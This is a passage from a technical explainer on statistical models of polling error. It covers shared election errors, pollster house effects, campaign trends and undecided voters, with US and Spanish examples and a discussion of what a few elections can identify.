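| Same, on election day | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Standard deviation of a single poll around p_i | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

The estimates in the first row are precise, with posterior standard deviations of 0.1 points or less. They are nearly the same as those in the second row, so the time trend contributes little on average.

If the common errors follow a bell curve around zero, an average absolute error of 2.1 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.6. The common error then accounts for roughly half of the squared error of a Senate or governor poll, and about a third for a presidential poll. Averaging seven polls of a Senate race reduces the typical error from about 3.8 points to 2.8, but adding more polls could not reduce it below about 2.6.

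A model of common error might estimate some even where none exists. To test for this, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues replaced every real poll with a simulated random sample of the same size and date from the actual electorate. The average absolute common error should then have been zero, and the model estimated 0.2 points. Because the average uses absolute values, a little noise always pushes it above zero. The model estimated the standard deviation of a single poll at 2.1 points, when the correct value was 2.0.

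The estimates of common error also change little under different priors. With priors five times as wide, they are the same to one decimal place. With priors that put common errors at only about 1 point, the Senate estimate falls from 2.1 to 2.0 and the other two stay the same. Several hundred races provide enough data to outweigh even a prior that is clearly too narrow.

The estimate of excess variance, τ², is less certain. When Shirani-Mehr and colleagues used an inverse gamma distribution, a traditional prior for variances that rules out values near zero, the estimated standard deviation of a presidential poll rose from 2.2 to 2.9 points. Random sampling alone gives a standard deviation of 2.0 points in either case, and subtracting its variance leaves a τ of about 0.9 points with the original prior and 2.1 with the inverse gamma. The other priors did not change the poll's standard deviation,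 but they were a weak test because the equations put the prior on τ² rather than τ, and even the narrowest version allows a τ of 10 points.

### Errors shared between races

The model treats the common errors of different races as separate draws, but the estimated errors are correlated across offices in the same state and year. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found correlations of 0.50 between presidential and Senate races, 0.45 between governor and Senate races, and 0.39 between governor and presidential races. They left out Utah in 2004, an extreme case with only two polls per race. Many people vote for one party throughout the ballot, so an unexpectedly high turnout of Democrats would make the polls wrong in the same direction for several offices.

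Polls may also share error because pollsters correct for refusals in similar ways and because some respondents misreport whom they support. The common error did not grow over the period, although the share of people who agreed to take part in surveys fell from 36% in 1998 to 9% in 2012. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that weighting may have corrected most of the error from refusals but little of the error from uncertain turnout. They did not test this explanation, and the data do not show how pollsters chose or weighted respondents in individual polls.

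Correlated errors matter most for forecasts that depend on several states. Suppose a candidate has an 80% chance in each of three states and must win at least one. If the polling errors are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.8%. If the states share one error, it is 20%. On the day before the 2016 election, the New York Times put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning at 85%. Donald Trump beat the forecasts by only about 2 points, but did so in nearly all the key states.

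Because states share errors, the 608 races also contain less information than 608 independent elections would. The 179 presidential races come from only four elections, from 2000 to 2012, and the model has no term for an error that affects the whole country in one year. Such errors seem to have become more important. *Electoral predictors of polling errors* (Chen, Körtner and colleagues, 2023) fitted the same model to Senate races from 1990 to 2022 and found that the common errors differed widely between states in the 1990s but became smaller and more alike from the early 2000s.

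The linear time trend is another simplification. Tierney and Volfovsky estimate that it makes the common errors about 10% too extreme in presidential races and 25% in Senate races.

### House effects and the line between bias and variance

The model has no house effects, so its excess variance includes differences between firms. The 2.8-point figure for Senate polls therefore overstates how much repeated polls by one firm would differ.

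Shirani-Mehr and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no perfect separation between bias and variance". They reason that each source of variation a modeller adds to the equation for p_i increases the estimated bias and reduces the estimated variance. This is true of the bias of single polls, but *Survey Statistics* shows with a short derivation that it need not be true of the common error.

In the earlier example, three firms report 53, 51 and 49% for a party that wins 48%. Without house effects, all three polls have a bias of 3 points, whose square is 9, and the scatter around their average has a variance of 2.7. With house effects of +2, 0 and −2, the polls have biases of 5, 3 and 1 points, the average squared bias is 11.7, and no scatter remains. The house effects move 2.7 from variance to squared bias, but the total squared error is still 11.7 and the common error is still 3 points.

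The common error changes when the firms that poll a race lean the same way. Suppose half the polls of a Senate race come from a firm that leans 2 points Republican wherever it polls, and the other firms have no lean. That firm shifts the race's polling average 1 point toward the Republican. A model without house effects includes this point in the common error, while a model that estimates the firm's lean from many races can separate it out.

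### Undecided voters and the polls of 2016

*Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (Bon, Ballard and Baffour, 2019) added house effects and a term for undecided voters to the model. It used 1,905 polls from the last 35 days of 129 state presidential races between 2004 and 2016.

Two-party shares leave out undecided respondents, which amounts to assuming that they will divide in the same proportions as everyone else. If a poll has 46% for the Democrat, 44% for the Republican and 10% undecided, the Republican's two-party share is 48.9%. If the undecided then vote six to four for the Republican, the race ends in a tie, and the poll was 1.1 points too low for the Republican even though every respondent told the truth. The extended equation allows for this:

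$$\text{logit}(p_i) = \text{logit}(v_e) + c_e + b_e t_i + h_j - \gamma_g u_e$$

The model estimates u_e, the share of voters still undecided on election day, from a trend line through the undecided percentages in the race's polls. The coefficient γ_g measures how far the undecided voters departed from a proportional split, with positive values favouring the Republican. It has one value for each of 12 groups of races, formed by the four election years and three kinds of outcome: a Republican win by more than 6 points, a Democratic win by more than 6 points, or a closer race.

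The house effects for the 39 firms with at least eight polls range from 1.6 points toward the Republicans for Remington Research Group to 1.3 points toward the Democrats for the University of New Hampshire. Moving them out of the variance lowered the average standard deviation of a poll only from 2.3 to 2.2 points. More firms leaned clearly Republican than clearly Democratic, but this overall skew is less certain than the differences between firms. The model has no sum-to-zero constraint, so a lean common to all firms could appear in either the house effects or the common errors, depending mainly on the priors.

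The next table gives the results by year. All figures except those in the last two rows are average absolute values in points of two-party share. The parts can have opposite signs, so these averages do not add up to the total.

| | 2004 | 2008 | 2012 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total bias, original model | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Total bias, extended model | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Part from undecided voters | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
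| Part from house effects | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Standard deviation of a poll, extended model | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Undecided on election day (%) | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 5.5 |

The polls of 2016 were about as noisy as those of earlier years, but their bias was roughly twice as large. Bon and colleagues attribute most of the increase to undecided voters, who were more numerous than before and favoured Trump. Without the undecided term, the average bias on election day in 2016 falls from 2.4 to 1.1 points, similar to the earlier elections. Splitting the undecided evenly between the parties, instead of proportionally, gives similar results.

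The evidence that undecided voters caused the error is weaker than it appears from these numbers. The undecided term is the only one in the equation with a separate coefficient for each year, so the 2016 coefficient would tend to absorb any error that the 2016 polls shared for another reason. Bon and colleagues describe their results as an association. They could not include another leading explanation, that many state polls had too many college graduates and did not correct for it.

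Converting the coefficients to vote shares helps show whether they are plausible. Near an even split, a coefficient of γ means that the Republican's share of the undecided exceeds a proportional split by about γ/4. In the close states of 2016 the estimate is 1.08, which implies that about 77% of the undecided would have voted for Trump (95% interval 60 to 94%). That share is large but possible, particularly since Bon and colleagues also count as undecided people who had chosen a candidate but would not tell the pollster.

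In the strongly Democratic states, the estimate is 2.81. In a state where Trump had 40% of the two-party vote, this would require about 107% of undecided voters to vote for him. Some of the error the model assigns to undecided voters in those states must therefore have had another cause.

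## A model with firm, election and trend terms together: Spain, 2016 to 2019

Jackman's model covers one election, and the American model of 608 state races has no house effects. To estimate house effects, common errors and trends together, an analyst needs polls from several firms in each election to measure the error they share. The same firms must also appear in several elections so that the analyst can measure the bias each one repeats. Montalvo, Papaspiliopoulos and Stumpf-Fétizon (2016) built a model for Spain that estimates all three, in *Predicting elections with emerging political parties*.

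Garcia Montalvo and colleagues wanted to forecast the general election of December 2015. Until then the conservative Popular Party (PP) and the Socialists (PSOE) had shared 75 to 85% of the Spanish vote. In 2015 two parties new to parliament, Podemos on the left and Ciudadanos in the centre, won 109 of its 350 seats. Forecasts based on past results could not handle parties that had none, so most of the information about the national vote had to come from polls. The journal version of the paper, published in 2019, also forecasts the 2016 election.

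### The equation for several parties

When several parties compete, a poll gives a list of shares instead of a single number. Bold letters stand for such lists, with one entry per party:

$$\mathbf{y}_i = \mathbf{v}_e + \mathbf{c}_e + \mathbf{h}_j + \mathbf{b}_e t_i + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_i, \qquad \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_i \sim N(\mathbf{0}, \Sigma_j)$$

The four error terms are those of the basic equation. The lists leave out one party, because the shares add up to 100% and the last one follows from the others. The effects have normal priors with a mean of zero:

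$$\mathbf{c}_e \sim N(\mathbf{0}, \Sigma_c), \qquad \mathbf{h}_j \sim N(\mathbf{0}, \Sigma_h), \qquad \mathbf{b}_e \sim N(\mathbf{0}, \Sigma_b)$$

Each Σ is a covariance matrix. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the effects for each party, and its other entries measure how the effects for each pair of parties vary together. A firm that overstates the PSOE will often understate the PP, for example, which makes its error on the gap between them larger. If house effects have a standard deviation of 1 point for each party and are uncorrelated, a firm's bias on the gap has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. With a correlation of −0.5, that standard deviation rises to 1.7 points.

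Giving the common error a mean of zero implies that, before any data arrive, the polling industry is as likely to err in one direction as the other. The model therefore never predicts that the next common error will favour a particular party. It can correct a forecast for house effects and the trend, but the common error only makes the forecast less certain. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues, however, allowed the common errors for each office to have a nonzero average.

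The noise matrix Σ_j differs between firms, because some may have steadier methods than others, but it does not depend on sample size. In early March 2004, Sigma Dos completed one poll of 12,500 people and another of 1,000. For a party with 42% support, random sampling gives standard deviations of 0.4 and 1.6 points, but the model treats the two polls as equally noisy.

The common error can have several causes. Garcia Montalvo and colleagues mention flaws that many firms' methods share and herding, in which firms adjust their figures to look like everyone else's. Herding makes polls agree more closely without making them more accurate. In this equation it reduces the noise, and if the firms converge on a wrong figure, the mistake becomes part of the common error.

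### How strongly two polls are related

Even before anyone estimates a single effect, the priors determine how closely any two polls should agree. Statisticians find this by averaging over all the values the effects could take, which they call integrating them out. The polls then have a normal distribution centred on the election result, and the covariance between polls i and k is

$$\text{Cov}(\mathbf{y}_i, \mathbf{y}_k) = [e_i = e_k]\,(\Sigma_c + t_i t_k \Sigma_b) + [j_i = j_k]\,\Sigma_h + [i = k]\,\Sigma_{j_i}$$

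Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false.

Polls of the same election share its common error, which adds Σ_c to their covariance. They also share its trend, which adds a term proportional to t_i t_k. This term grows the further both polls are from election day, and is zero if either poll was taken on election day, when t = 0. Polls by the same firm share its house effect, which adds Σ_h even if the polls are years apart. Noise is specific to each poll, so it adds only to that poll's variance.

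With a single party, the matrices become variances. Suppose the standard deviations are 2 points for the common error, 1 for house effects, 0.05 per day for the slope of the trend, and 2 for noise. The variances are then 4, 1, 0.0025 and 4.

| Pair of polls | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two firms, same election, 10 and 5 days before the vote | 4 + 10 × 5 × 0.0025 = 4.125 | 0.45 |
| One firm, same election, 10 and 5 days before the vote | 4.125 + 1 = 5.125 | 0.56 |
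| One firm, two elections | 1 | 0.11 |
| Two firms, two elections | 0 | 0 |

Most of the correlation between polls comes from the election and little from the firm. The correlation between one firm's errors in two elections is low, so a firm's last error alone is a poor predictor of its next one. If its final poll was 3 points too high last time, the model predicts that its next will be too high by only a ninth of that, or 0.3 points.

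The main practical reason for estimating the parts together is that other firms' polls help show how much of one firm's miss was shared. If many other firms were right on average in the earlier election, the common error was close to zero, so the firm's 3-point miss came from its own lean or from noise. Its estimated house effect then rises to a fifth of the miss, or 0.6 points. If all the others were 3 points too high as well, the estimate falls to about zero.

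### The limit on averaging

If n firms each publish one poll on the eve of the election, the standard deviation of their average is

$$\sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_h^2 + \sigma^2}{n}}$$

Only the second part shrinks as firms are added. The next table applies the formula to the standard deviations above.

| Firms polling on the eve | Standard deviation of their average | If only noise counted |
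|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 2.06 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 2.01 | 0.20 |

The 95% interval around the average of 20 polls should therefore extend about 4 points in each direction, not 0.9. Going from 5 firms to 100 reduces the standard deviation of the average by less than a quarter of a point. Halving the common error, to a σ_c of 1 point, would reduce it far more, to 1.4 points with only five firms.

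This limit applies to any sources whose errors are correlated, as Clemen and Winkler showed for normally distributed errors in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). A group of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and they found that the upper bound on this number tends to be remarkably low. In the example, one poll has a variance of 9 and the average of 20 has a variance of 4.25, so the 20 polls are worth 9/4.25, or 2.1, independent polls. Adding more firms could not raise this above 9/4, or 2.25.

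Twenty polls by a single firm also share its house effect, so their average has a standard deviation of 2.28 points, slightly higher than that of one poll from each of five firms. When twenty firms poll 30 days before the vote, the standard deviation of their average is 2.55 points, because the trend can move during the remaining month.

### Firm biases, common errors and trends in Spain

The data are 157 national polls published in the 30 days before the elections of 1996, 2000, 2004, 2008 and 2011. To forecast 2015, Garcia Montalvo and colleagues added 51 polls from the last month of that campaign. They estimated house effects for 45 firms with an average of fewer than five polls each, so partial pooling strongly influences the results.

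The house effects are mostly within 2 points of zero, and the common errors for the PP and the PSOE within about 4. The trend slopes reach roughly 0.1 points a day, or 3 points over the month. The values in the worked example are therefore realistic in size for Spain.

Several firms' leanings match the politics of the media that commission them. Sigma Dos, which polls mainly for the right-leaning newspaper El Mundo, consistently overstated the PP. Invymark, the pollster of the left-leaning television channel La Sexta, consistently overstated the PSOE. The state polling institute, the CIS, leaned toward neither party. Garcia Montalvo and colleagues describe the biases as generally consistent with "political expedience".

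The pattern suggests, but does not establish, that firms slant their figures to please clients. A newspaper may also choose a firm whose methods already produce results it likes. With 45 firms and so few polls each, some matches would arise by chance, and the comparison is informal. The gaps between firms can also change within a campaign, though the model assumes they stay the same. Around 10 February 2004, Sigma Dos had the PP 8.1 points ahead, while Opina, polling for the left-leaning radio network Cadena SER, had it 3 points ahead. By 6 March, the leads they reported were 4.5 and 3.5 points.

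The common errors are more serious. Together, the firms misjudged the gap between the PSOE and the PP by 7 points. If the two parties' errors were equal and opposite, each was 3.5 points of vote share, well above the average of about 2 points that Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found in American Senate races. Garcia Montalvo and colleagues conclude that such errors call into question both the quality of Spanish polling and the predictability of Spanish elections.

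Trends were large in many of the elections, even within the last 30 days, and polls sometimes moved sharply near the vote after a long stable period. Extending the trend line to election day usually came closer to the result than averaging the polls from those 30 days. The trend has to be extended in Spain because media there cannot publish polls in roughly the last week of the campaign. Newspapers in neighbouring Andorra can publish polls of Spanish elections until the day before the vote, but most of the data stop earlier.

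### The election of 2004

In 2004 the polls had a strong trend and a large common error, and a terrorist attack interrupted the campaign's final days. Seven firms completed polls between 1 and 8 March. In their last polls from that period, the PP led by 4.3 points on average, but the PSOE won by 4.9 points on 14 March, so their average missed the margin by 9.2 points.

An existing trend can explain some of this. The PP's lead in Sigma Dos polls fell from 8.1 points around 10 February to 2.8 points on 10 March, a drop of 0.18 points a day. If that trend had continued to election day, the PP would still have been 2.1 points ahead, which is 7 points from the result. A model with a linear trend has to treat such a gap mainly as shared error.

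On 11 March, bombs exploded on commuter trains in Madrid. Three firms polled shortly before the attack and again between that day and the vote. The gap moved toward the PSOE by 2.1 points in Sigma Dos's polls, 2.4 in TNS Demoscopia's and 3.5 in Opina's. Any one of these changes could be chance, but all three are in the same direction. The firms' last polls were still about 4 to 7 points short of the PSOE's winning margin, so either opinion kept moving or the polls were also wrong for other reasons.

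Researchers who questioned voters after the election reached contradictory conclusions about the effect of the bombings. Montalvo (2011), in *Voting after the Bombings*, instead used people who had voted before the attack as a control group, and found that the bombings had an important effect on the result. The common error for 2004 therefore includes a real change of opinion that no pollster could have measured a week earlier. That change still belongs in a forecaster's uncertainty, because something could also happen in the last week of the next campaign, but it makes the 2004 error a misleading measure of how badly Spanish firms poll.

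Garcia Montalvo and colleagues noticed that the common errors seem to have the same sign as the trends and a similar size, most clearly in 2004. A party falling in the polls tended to finish below the end of its trend line. If this pattern is real, a forecaster should extrapolate beyond the end of the trend line, but the model cannot do this because the common error and the slope are unrelated in its priors.

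A correlation ρ between them would add (t_i + t_k)ρσ_cσ_b to the covariance of two polls in the same election. This could change forecasts substantially. With the standard deviations of the worked example and a correlation of 0.5, a party falling by 0.1 points a day should finish 2 points below the end of its trend line. But five elections are too few to estimate ρ, because a correlation across five cases has to exceed about 0.88 to be distinguishable from zero by the usual significance test. Garcia Montalvo and colleagues drew no conclusion from the pattern for the same reason.

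### From an error model to a forecast

The model gives the probability of the polls for a known election result. Before an election, the forecaster knows the polls and wants the probability of each result. Bayes' theorem converts one into the other:

$$P(\text{result} \mid \text{polls}) \propto P(\text{polls} \mid \text{result}) \times P(\text{result})$$

For every possible result, the forecaster calculates how probable the published polls would be, multiplies by how plausible the result seemed beforehand (the prior), and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The simplest prior is flat, which makes every result equally plausible in advance. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, the forecast is then centred on the corrected polls and has the same spread as the polls' error around the true result. If 20 firms put a party at 40% on average on the eve of the vote, the forecast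 in the worked example is 40%, with a 95% interval from 36 to 44%.

This approach is a form of inverse regression, in which the analyst models the polls as a function of the result and then reverses the relationship to predict the result. An ordinary regression predicts the result directly from the average of the polls, so five elections provide only five data points for each type of party from which to estimate an intercept and a slope. The error model assumes that polls rise one for one with the result, apart from their errors, and estimates those errors from all 157 polls.

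The covariances also determine how much weight old and recent polls get. Suppose 20 firms put a party at 42% on average 27 days before the vote and at 40% a week before, when publication stops. A simple average is 41%. A straight line through the two points falls by 0.1 points a day and reaches 39.3% on election day. With the values of the worked example, the model's forecast is 39.8%. It continues the fall past the last polls, but at 0.07 points a day, because noise could have produced part of the difference between the two averages and the prior favours small slopes.

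In this forecast the recent average has a weight of 1.11 and the older one a weight of −0.11. The negative weight means that higher support a month ago lowers the forecast, because it implies a steeper decline. The forecast has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, almost all of it from the common error.

A forecaster can replace the flat prior with other information, as Garcia Montalvo and colleagues did with a CIS survey of 17,452 people from the autumn of 2015. They estimated how people with each combination of province, age, sex, education and other traits would vote, and used census data to weight these groups by size. They then simulated many possible results in Spain's 52 provinces, added each simulation up to a national result, and weighted it by the probability of the published polls given that result. The final forecasts were weighted averages of the simulations.

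They deliberately made the survey's prediction of the national vote vague, so that the polls would dominate the combined forecast. The survey got a weight of about 35%. For the PP, the polls model alone predicted 29.3% and the survey model 24.4%. Weighting these at 65% and 35% gives 27.6%, close to the combined forecast of 27.5%. Adding the survey made the national forecasts for both large parties worse in 2015 and in 2016. They included it to predict seats, because Spain allocates seats by province and almost all polls are national. In 2015, the combined forecast was close for the PP, with 125 seats against the 123 it won, but too low for the PSOE, with 75 against 90.

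### How the forecasts performed

Garcia Montalvo and colleagues compared the polls model, using a flat prior, to a regression of the election result on the average of the last month's polls. Neither method used the result of the election it was forecasting. The table shows the size of each error in percentage points of all votes. They give figures for the simple average only for 2015.

| | Result (%) | Polls model | Regression on the average | Simple average |
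|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSOE, 2015 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 5.7 | 0.9 |
| PP, 2015 | 28.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| PSOE, 2016 | 22.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 | – |
| PP, 2016 | 33.0 | 2.8 | 2.7 | – |

In 2015, modelling the biases reduced the error only slightly compared with averaging the polls, by 0.2 points for the PSOE and 0.6 for the PP. Polls share an error of around 2 points in a typical election, so differences this small in one election cannot show which method is better. Garcia Montalvo and colleagues found no large advantage for modelling the biases in 2015 and report similar conclusions for 2016.

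The model's advantage over the regression comes entirely from the regression's 5.7-point miss on the PSOE in 2015. Across the other three forecasts, the regression has the smaller average error, 1.1 points against 1.5. The miss may have happened because the regression for the main challenging party relied on earlier elections in which every challenger won more than a third of the vote, whereas the PSOE won 22%. The polling average was within a point of the result, and the regression moved it more than 5 points away. The error model avoids this kind of failure by assuming that polls rise one for one with the result, but a simple average of the polls avoids it too.

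Garcia Montalvo and colleagues argue that their model would do much better than an average of the polls when the polls move strongly in the last month. This is reasonable, given how often extending the trend helped between 1996 and 2011. But they estimated the model from those same elections, and they did not test it by leaving out one election and forecasting that election from the others.

The new parties, Podemos and Ciudadanos, were a harder test because they had no earlier general-election results at national scale to compare the polls with. The data could show how firms differed on these parties, but not how large their shared error might be. The polls overstated Ciudadanos right up to the election. Its 40 seats were far into the lower tail of the forecast, while the PP, the PSOE and Podemos all finished near their most likely values.

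The case for the model is stronger for estimating uncertainty than for improving accuracy. The simple average of the 51 polls from 2015 missed the PP's vote share by 1.2 points. If the polls had only independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, their average would have a standard deviation of 0.28 points, and the miss would be more than four standard deviations. If they also share a common error with a standard deviation of 2 points, a 1.2-point miss is ordinary. Even the 2.8-point miss on the PP in 2016 is within the 95% interval of about ±4 points. The interval's reliability depends on the estimate of σ_c, which is very uncertain because each of the five elections supplies only one common error.

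## What a handful of elections can and cannot identify

A shortage of elections limits what polls can show about house effects and trends, as well as the estimate of σ_c. Some quantities can't be estimated at all without an added assumption. These limits come from the basic equation, so they apply in any country. The numerical examples below use the standard deviations from the Spanish worked example: 2 points for the common error, 1 for house effects, 2 for the noise in a poll and 0.05 a day for the slope of the trend.

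### A lean shared by every firm in every election

Suppose 20 firms poll five elections, and their polls overstate a party by 2 points on average. The election results settle the size of the lean but not what to call it, because for any constant k

$$(h_j + k) + (c_e - k) = h_j + c_e$$

The label matters for the next forecast, since house effects carry over to a new election and common errors do not.

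In a model without a sum-to-zero constraint, the zero-mean priors decide. If a lean of L points is split into a for the house effects and L − a for the common errors, the most probable split for J firms and E elections minimises

$$\frac{J a^2}{\sigma_h^2} + \frac{E(L-a)^2}{\sigma_c^2}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad a = L\,\frac{E/\sigma_c^2}{J/\sigma_h^2 + E/\sigma_c^2}$$

With 20 firms and five elections, the model attributes 0.1 of the 2 points to house effects and 1.9 to common errors. With three firms and 20 elections, it would attribute 1.25 points to house effects. In the first case, the standard deviation of the split is only 0.2 points. This precision comes entirely from the priors, though it looks like strong evidence. The priors treat the 20 house effects as independent draws around zero, which makes their average almost certain to be within half a point of zero.

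Shirani-Mehr and colleagues let the common errors have a nonzero mean. With a flat prior on that mean, such a model attributes the whole lean in the same data to it and predicts that the next polls will be 2 points too high, with a standard deviation of 0.9 for the estimated mean. The zero-mean model predicts an error of 0.1 points. The two models therefore give quite different forecasts after a run of misses in one direction, such as the American polls' understatement of support for Donald Trump.

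Polls taken before an election can't test the mean that a forecaster assumes for the polling error. Han, Gelman and Vehtari (2025), in *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling*, demonstrated this with *The Economist*'s forecasting model and the polls available two weeks before the 2016 US election. They moved the prior mean of the polling error 0.75 standard deviations from zero, or about 1 point in an even race. This shifted the forecasts for Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, as well as the probability of winning the election. They conclude that a headline probability of 80% or more can depend heavily on the assumption that the error is centred on zero.

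Cademartori (2023), in *Identifiability and Falsifiability*, gives a formula for how much one unknown obscures another. In the simplest case, an observation is the sum of two unknowns and noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the unknowns are a common error and a house effect, the information that one poll carries about the common error is

$$I = \tfrac12 \log\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{1+\sigma_h^2}\right)$$

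and the poll reduces the standard deviation of c from σ_c to σ_c e^(−I). Starting from 2 points, it falls to 0.9 if the firm has no house effect and to 1.2 if σ_h is 1. If σ_h is 7.5, the value Jackman used in Australia, it falls only to 1.9. A wide prior on house effects may seem cautious, but it leaves the poll with almost nothing to say about the common error.

### The spread of the common error

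Even if analysts could observe the common errors exactly, a few elections would say little about σ_c. Let s be the root mean square of E observed errors. If the errors are independent and normal with a mean of zero, E s²/σ_c² follows a chi-squared distribution with E degrees of freedom, so a 95% interval for σ_c is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{E}{\chi^2_{0.975,E}}} \quad \text{to} \quad s\sqrt{\frac{E}{\chi^2_{0.025,E}}}$$

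The 95% interval for σ_c, the standard deviation of the shared election error, runs from 0.62 to 2.45 times the estimate with five elections and from 0.77 to 1.44 times with twenty. If five elections give an estimate of 2 points, the interval is 1.2 to 4.9 points. If the analyst must also estimate the mean error, the five-election interval widens to 0.60 to 2.87 times the estimate. Estimating σ_c to within 10% would take about 190 elections, or more than 750 years of American presidential races.

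More polls per election barely improve the estimate of σ_c². If 20 firms poll each election once, their average misses the common error by about half a point. Removing that half point would reduce the standard error of the estimated σ_c² by 6%, while doubling the number of elections would reduce it by 29%.

In other fields, researchers can sometimes choose between collecting more data on the same groups and collecting data on new ones. Cademartori simulated this choice with three data sets, each containing two measurements from each of 20 groups. For the same budget, a researcher could add eight measurements per group or take two from each of 20 new groups. In one data set, new groups reduced the uncertainty about the overall mean to 71% of its original value, while extra measurements reduced it only to 94%. In another, extra measurements did better, and in the third the two methods tied.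 Which option is better depends on how much groups differ compared with the noise within them. Elections differ a lot compared with the noise in an average of 20 polls, so pollsters need data from new elections, which they can't get on demand.

This uncertainty should also widen forecasts. When σ_c is estimated from five elections, the next common error divided by the estimate s follows a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution. If s is 2 points, the 95% interval for the next error is ±5.1 points. A forecaster who treats the estimate as exact would use ±3.9 points, which would contain the next error about 89% of the time.

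### Firms that polled only once

An analyst can compare firms that polled different elections only if other firms polled both. In the next table, firms A and B polled only election 1, and firms C and D polled only election 2. The entries are errors in points, without noise.

| | Election 1 | Election 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A | +3 | – |
| Firm B | +1 | – |
| Firm C | – | −1 |
| Firm D | – | −3 |

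One possible explanation is that the polls of election 1 shared an error of +2, those of election 2 shared an error of −2, and the firms' house effects are +1, −1, +1 and −1. Another is that neither election had a shared error, and the house effects are +3, +1, −1 and −3. Both fit exactly. With the usual standard deviations, the priors make the first explanation about 1,100 times as probable as the second. If σ_h were 3 and σ_c were 1, they would make the second about 20 times as probable as the first.

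A fifth firm that polled both elections, with errors of +2 and −2, would resolve this. Subtracting one error from the other cancels the firm's lean, so the common errors must differ by 4 points. In real data this estimate is imprecise, because noise in the two polls gives the difference a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Four such firms would reduce it to 1.4. If the firms and elections fall into separate groups, and no firm polled elections in more than one group, each group has its own arbitrary constant k.

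The linking firm's lean also has to stay the same from one election to the next, and polls from a single election can't show whether it does. This problem affects even the large American data sets. Bon and colleagues count each state's presidential contest in each year as a separate election, so a firm that polled ten states in 2016 has a record of ten elections. But all ten took place on the same date, so the firm's estimated house effect may include errors it made only that year.

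### When a firm's lean changes between elections

A firm may change its weighting, or the same weighting may work well in one election and badly in the next. A firm-by-election effect, g_je, represents the part of firm j's lean that is specific to election e:

$$y_i = v_e + c_e + h_j + g_{je} + b_e t_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad g_{je} \sim N(0, \sigma_g^2)$$

The Spanish model of Garcia Montalvo and colleagues has no term for a firm's temporary lean. It treats this lean as independent noise that should average out over the firm's polls, but every poll the firm publishes during the campaign shares the same lean.

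Suppose σ_g is 1.5 points and a firm's ten polls in one campaign are 3 points above the other firms' on average. A model without g treats the ten polls as independent, each with a noise variance of roughly 4 + 2.25, and estimates a lasting house effect of 1.8 points with a standard deviation of 0.6. With g in the model, the estimate is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.9, because the ten polls provide only as much information as about 2.4 independent ones. Even with a thousand polls from that campaign, the estimated lasting house effect would be no more than 31% of the deviation, since σ_h² is 31% of σ_h² + σ_g².

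Omitting g matters less for a forecast of the vote. If five firms publish ten polls each on the eve of an election, the standard deviation of their average is 2.17 points, and a model without g gives 2.08. The two figures are close because the common error accounts for most of both. The overconfidence mainly affects claims about particular firms and forecasts that depend on one or two of them.

Estimating σ_g requires several polls by the same firm within a campaign, to separate temporary leans from noise, and polls by the same firms in several elections, to separate temporary leans from lasting ones. The 45 Spanish firms averaged fewer than five polls each, so few could have supplied both.

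### Trend or common error

If every poll of an election came from the same day, ten days before the vote, the data would determine only the sum c_e + 10b_e. A common error of 2 points with no trend would fit as well as no common error and a trend of 0.2 points a day. Polls from different dates can separate the two, but only if the dates are far enough apart. For n polls with average date t̄ and a standard deviation of dates s_t, a regression with a straight-line trend estimates the election-day error with variance

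$$\text{Var}(\hat c_e) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + \frac{\bar t^{\,2}}{s_t^2}\right)$$

With 20 polls centred on day ten, the standard deviation of the estimated common error is 0.45 points if the model has no trend term. Adding a trend term raises it to 0.9 points if the poll dates have a standard deviation of six days, and to 2.3 points if they have a standard deviation of two days. In the two-day case, the estimates of the error and the slope have a correlation of −0.98, so almost any increase in one can be offset by a decrease in the other. In Cademartori's regression examples, each coefficient likewise becomes less certain as the two predictors become more alike.

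A prior on the slope restores the precision. With σ_b at 0.05 points a day, the standard deviation in the two-day case falls from 2.3 to 0.66. Nearly all of this improvement comes from the prior, since the standard deviation would be 0.67 if the polls contained no information about the slope. The division between trend and error affects a forecast only if the next election's polls are taken closer to or further from the vote than past polls were, for instance because a country changes its ban on publishing polls.

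Shirani-Mehr and colleagues report similar results without a trend term, so the trade-off hardly affects averages over hundreds of races. It can still change the estimates for a particular year. Tierney and Volfovsky replaced the straight-line trend with a random walk and got much more consistent errors across states for 2008, a turbulent campaign that a straight line describes badly.

### The cost of adding terms

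Another term in the model might address each of these problems, but Cademartori argues that adding terms tends to make either the parameters harder to identify or a bad fit harder to detect. The argument rests on mathematical bounds that may be loose, so it doesn't rule out successful additions. As a remedy, it suggests a prior that ties parameters to one another. The sum-to-zero constraint is one example, since it fixes the average lean across all firms but barely constrains any one firm's lean.

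Cademartori uses *The Economist*'s model as an extended example. The model treats each national poll as a random sample with added biases, so the polls should vary by at least the amount that sampling error alone would produce, about 1.5 points for polls of 1,000 people. In the last ten days of the campaign, the national polls varied much less than polls simulated from the fitted model.

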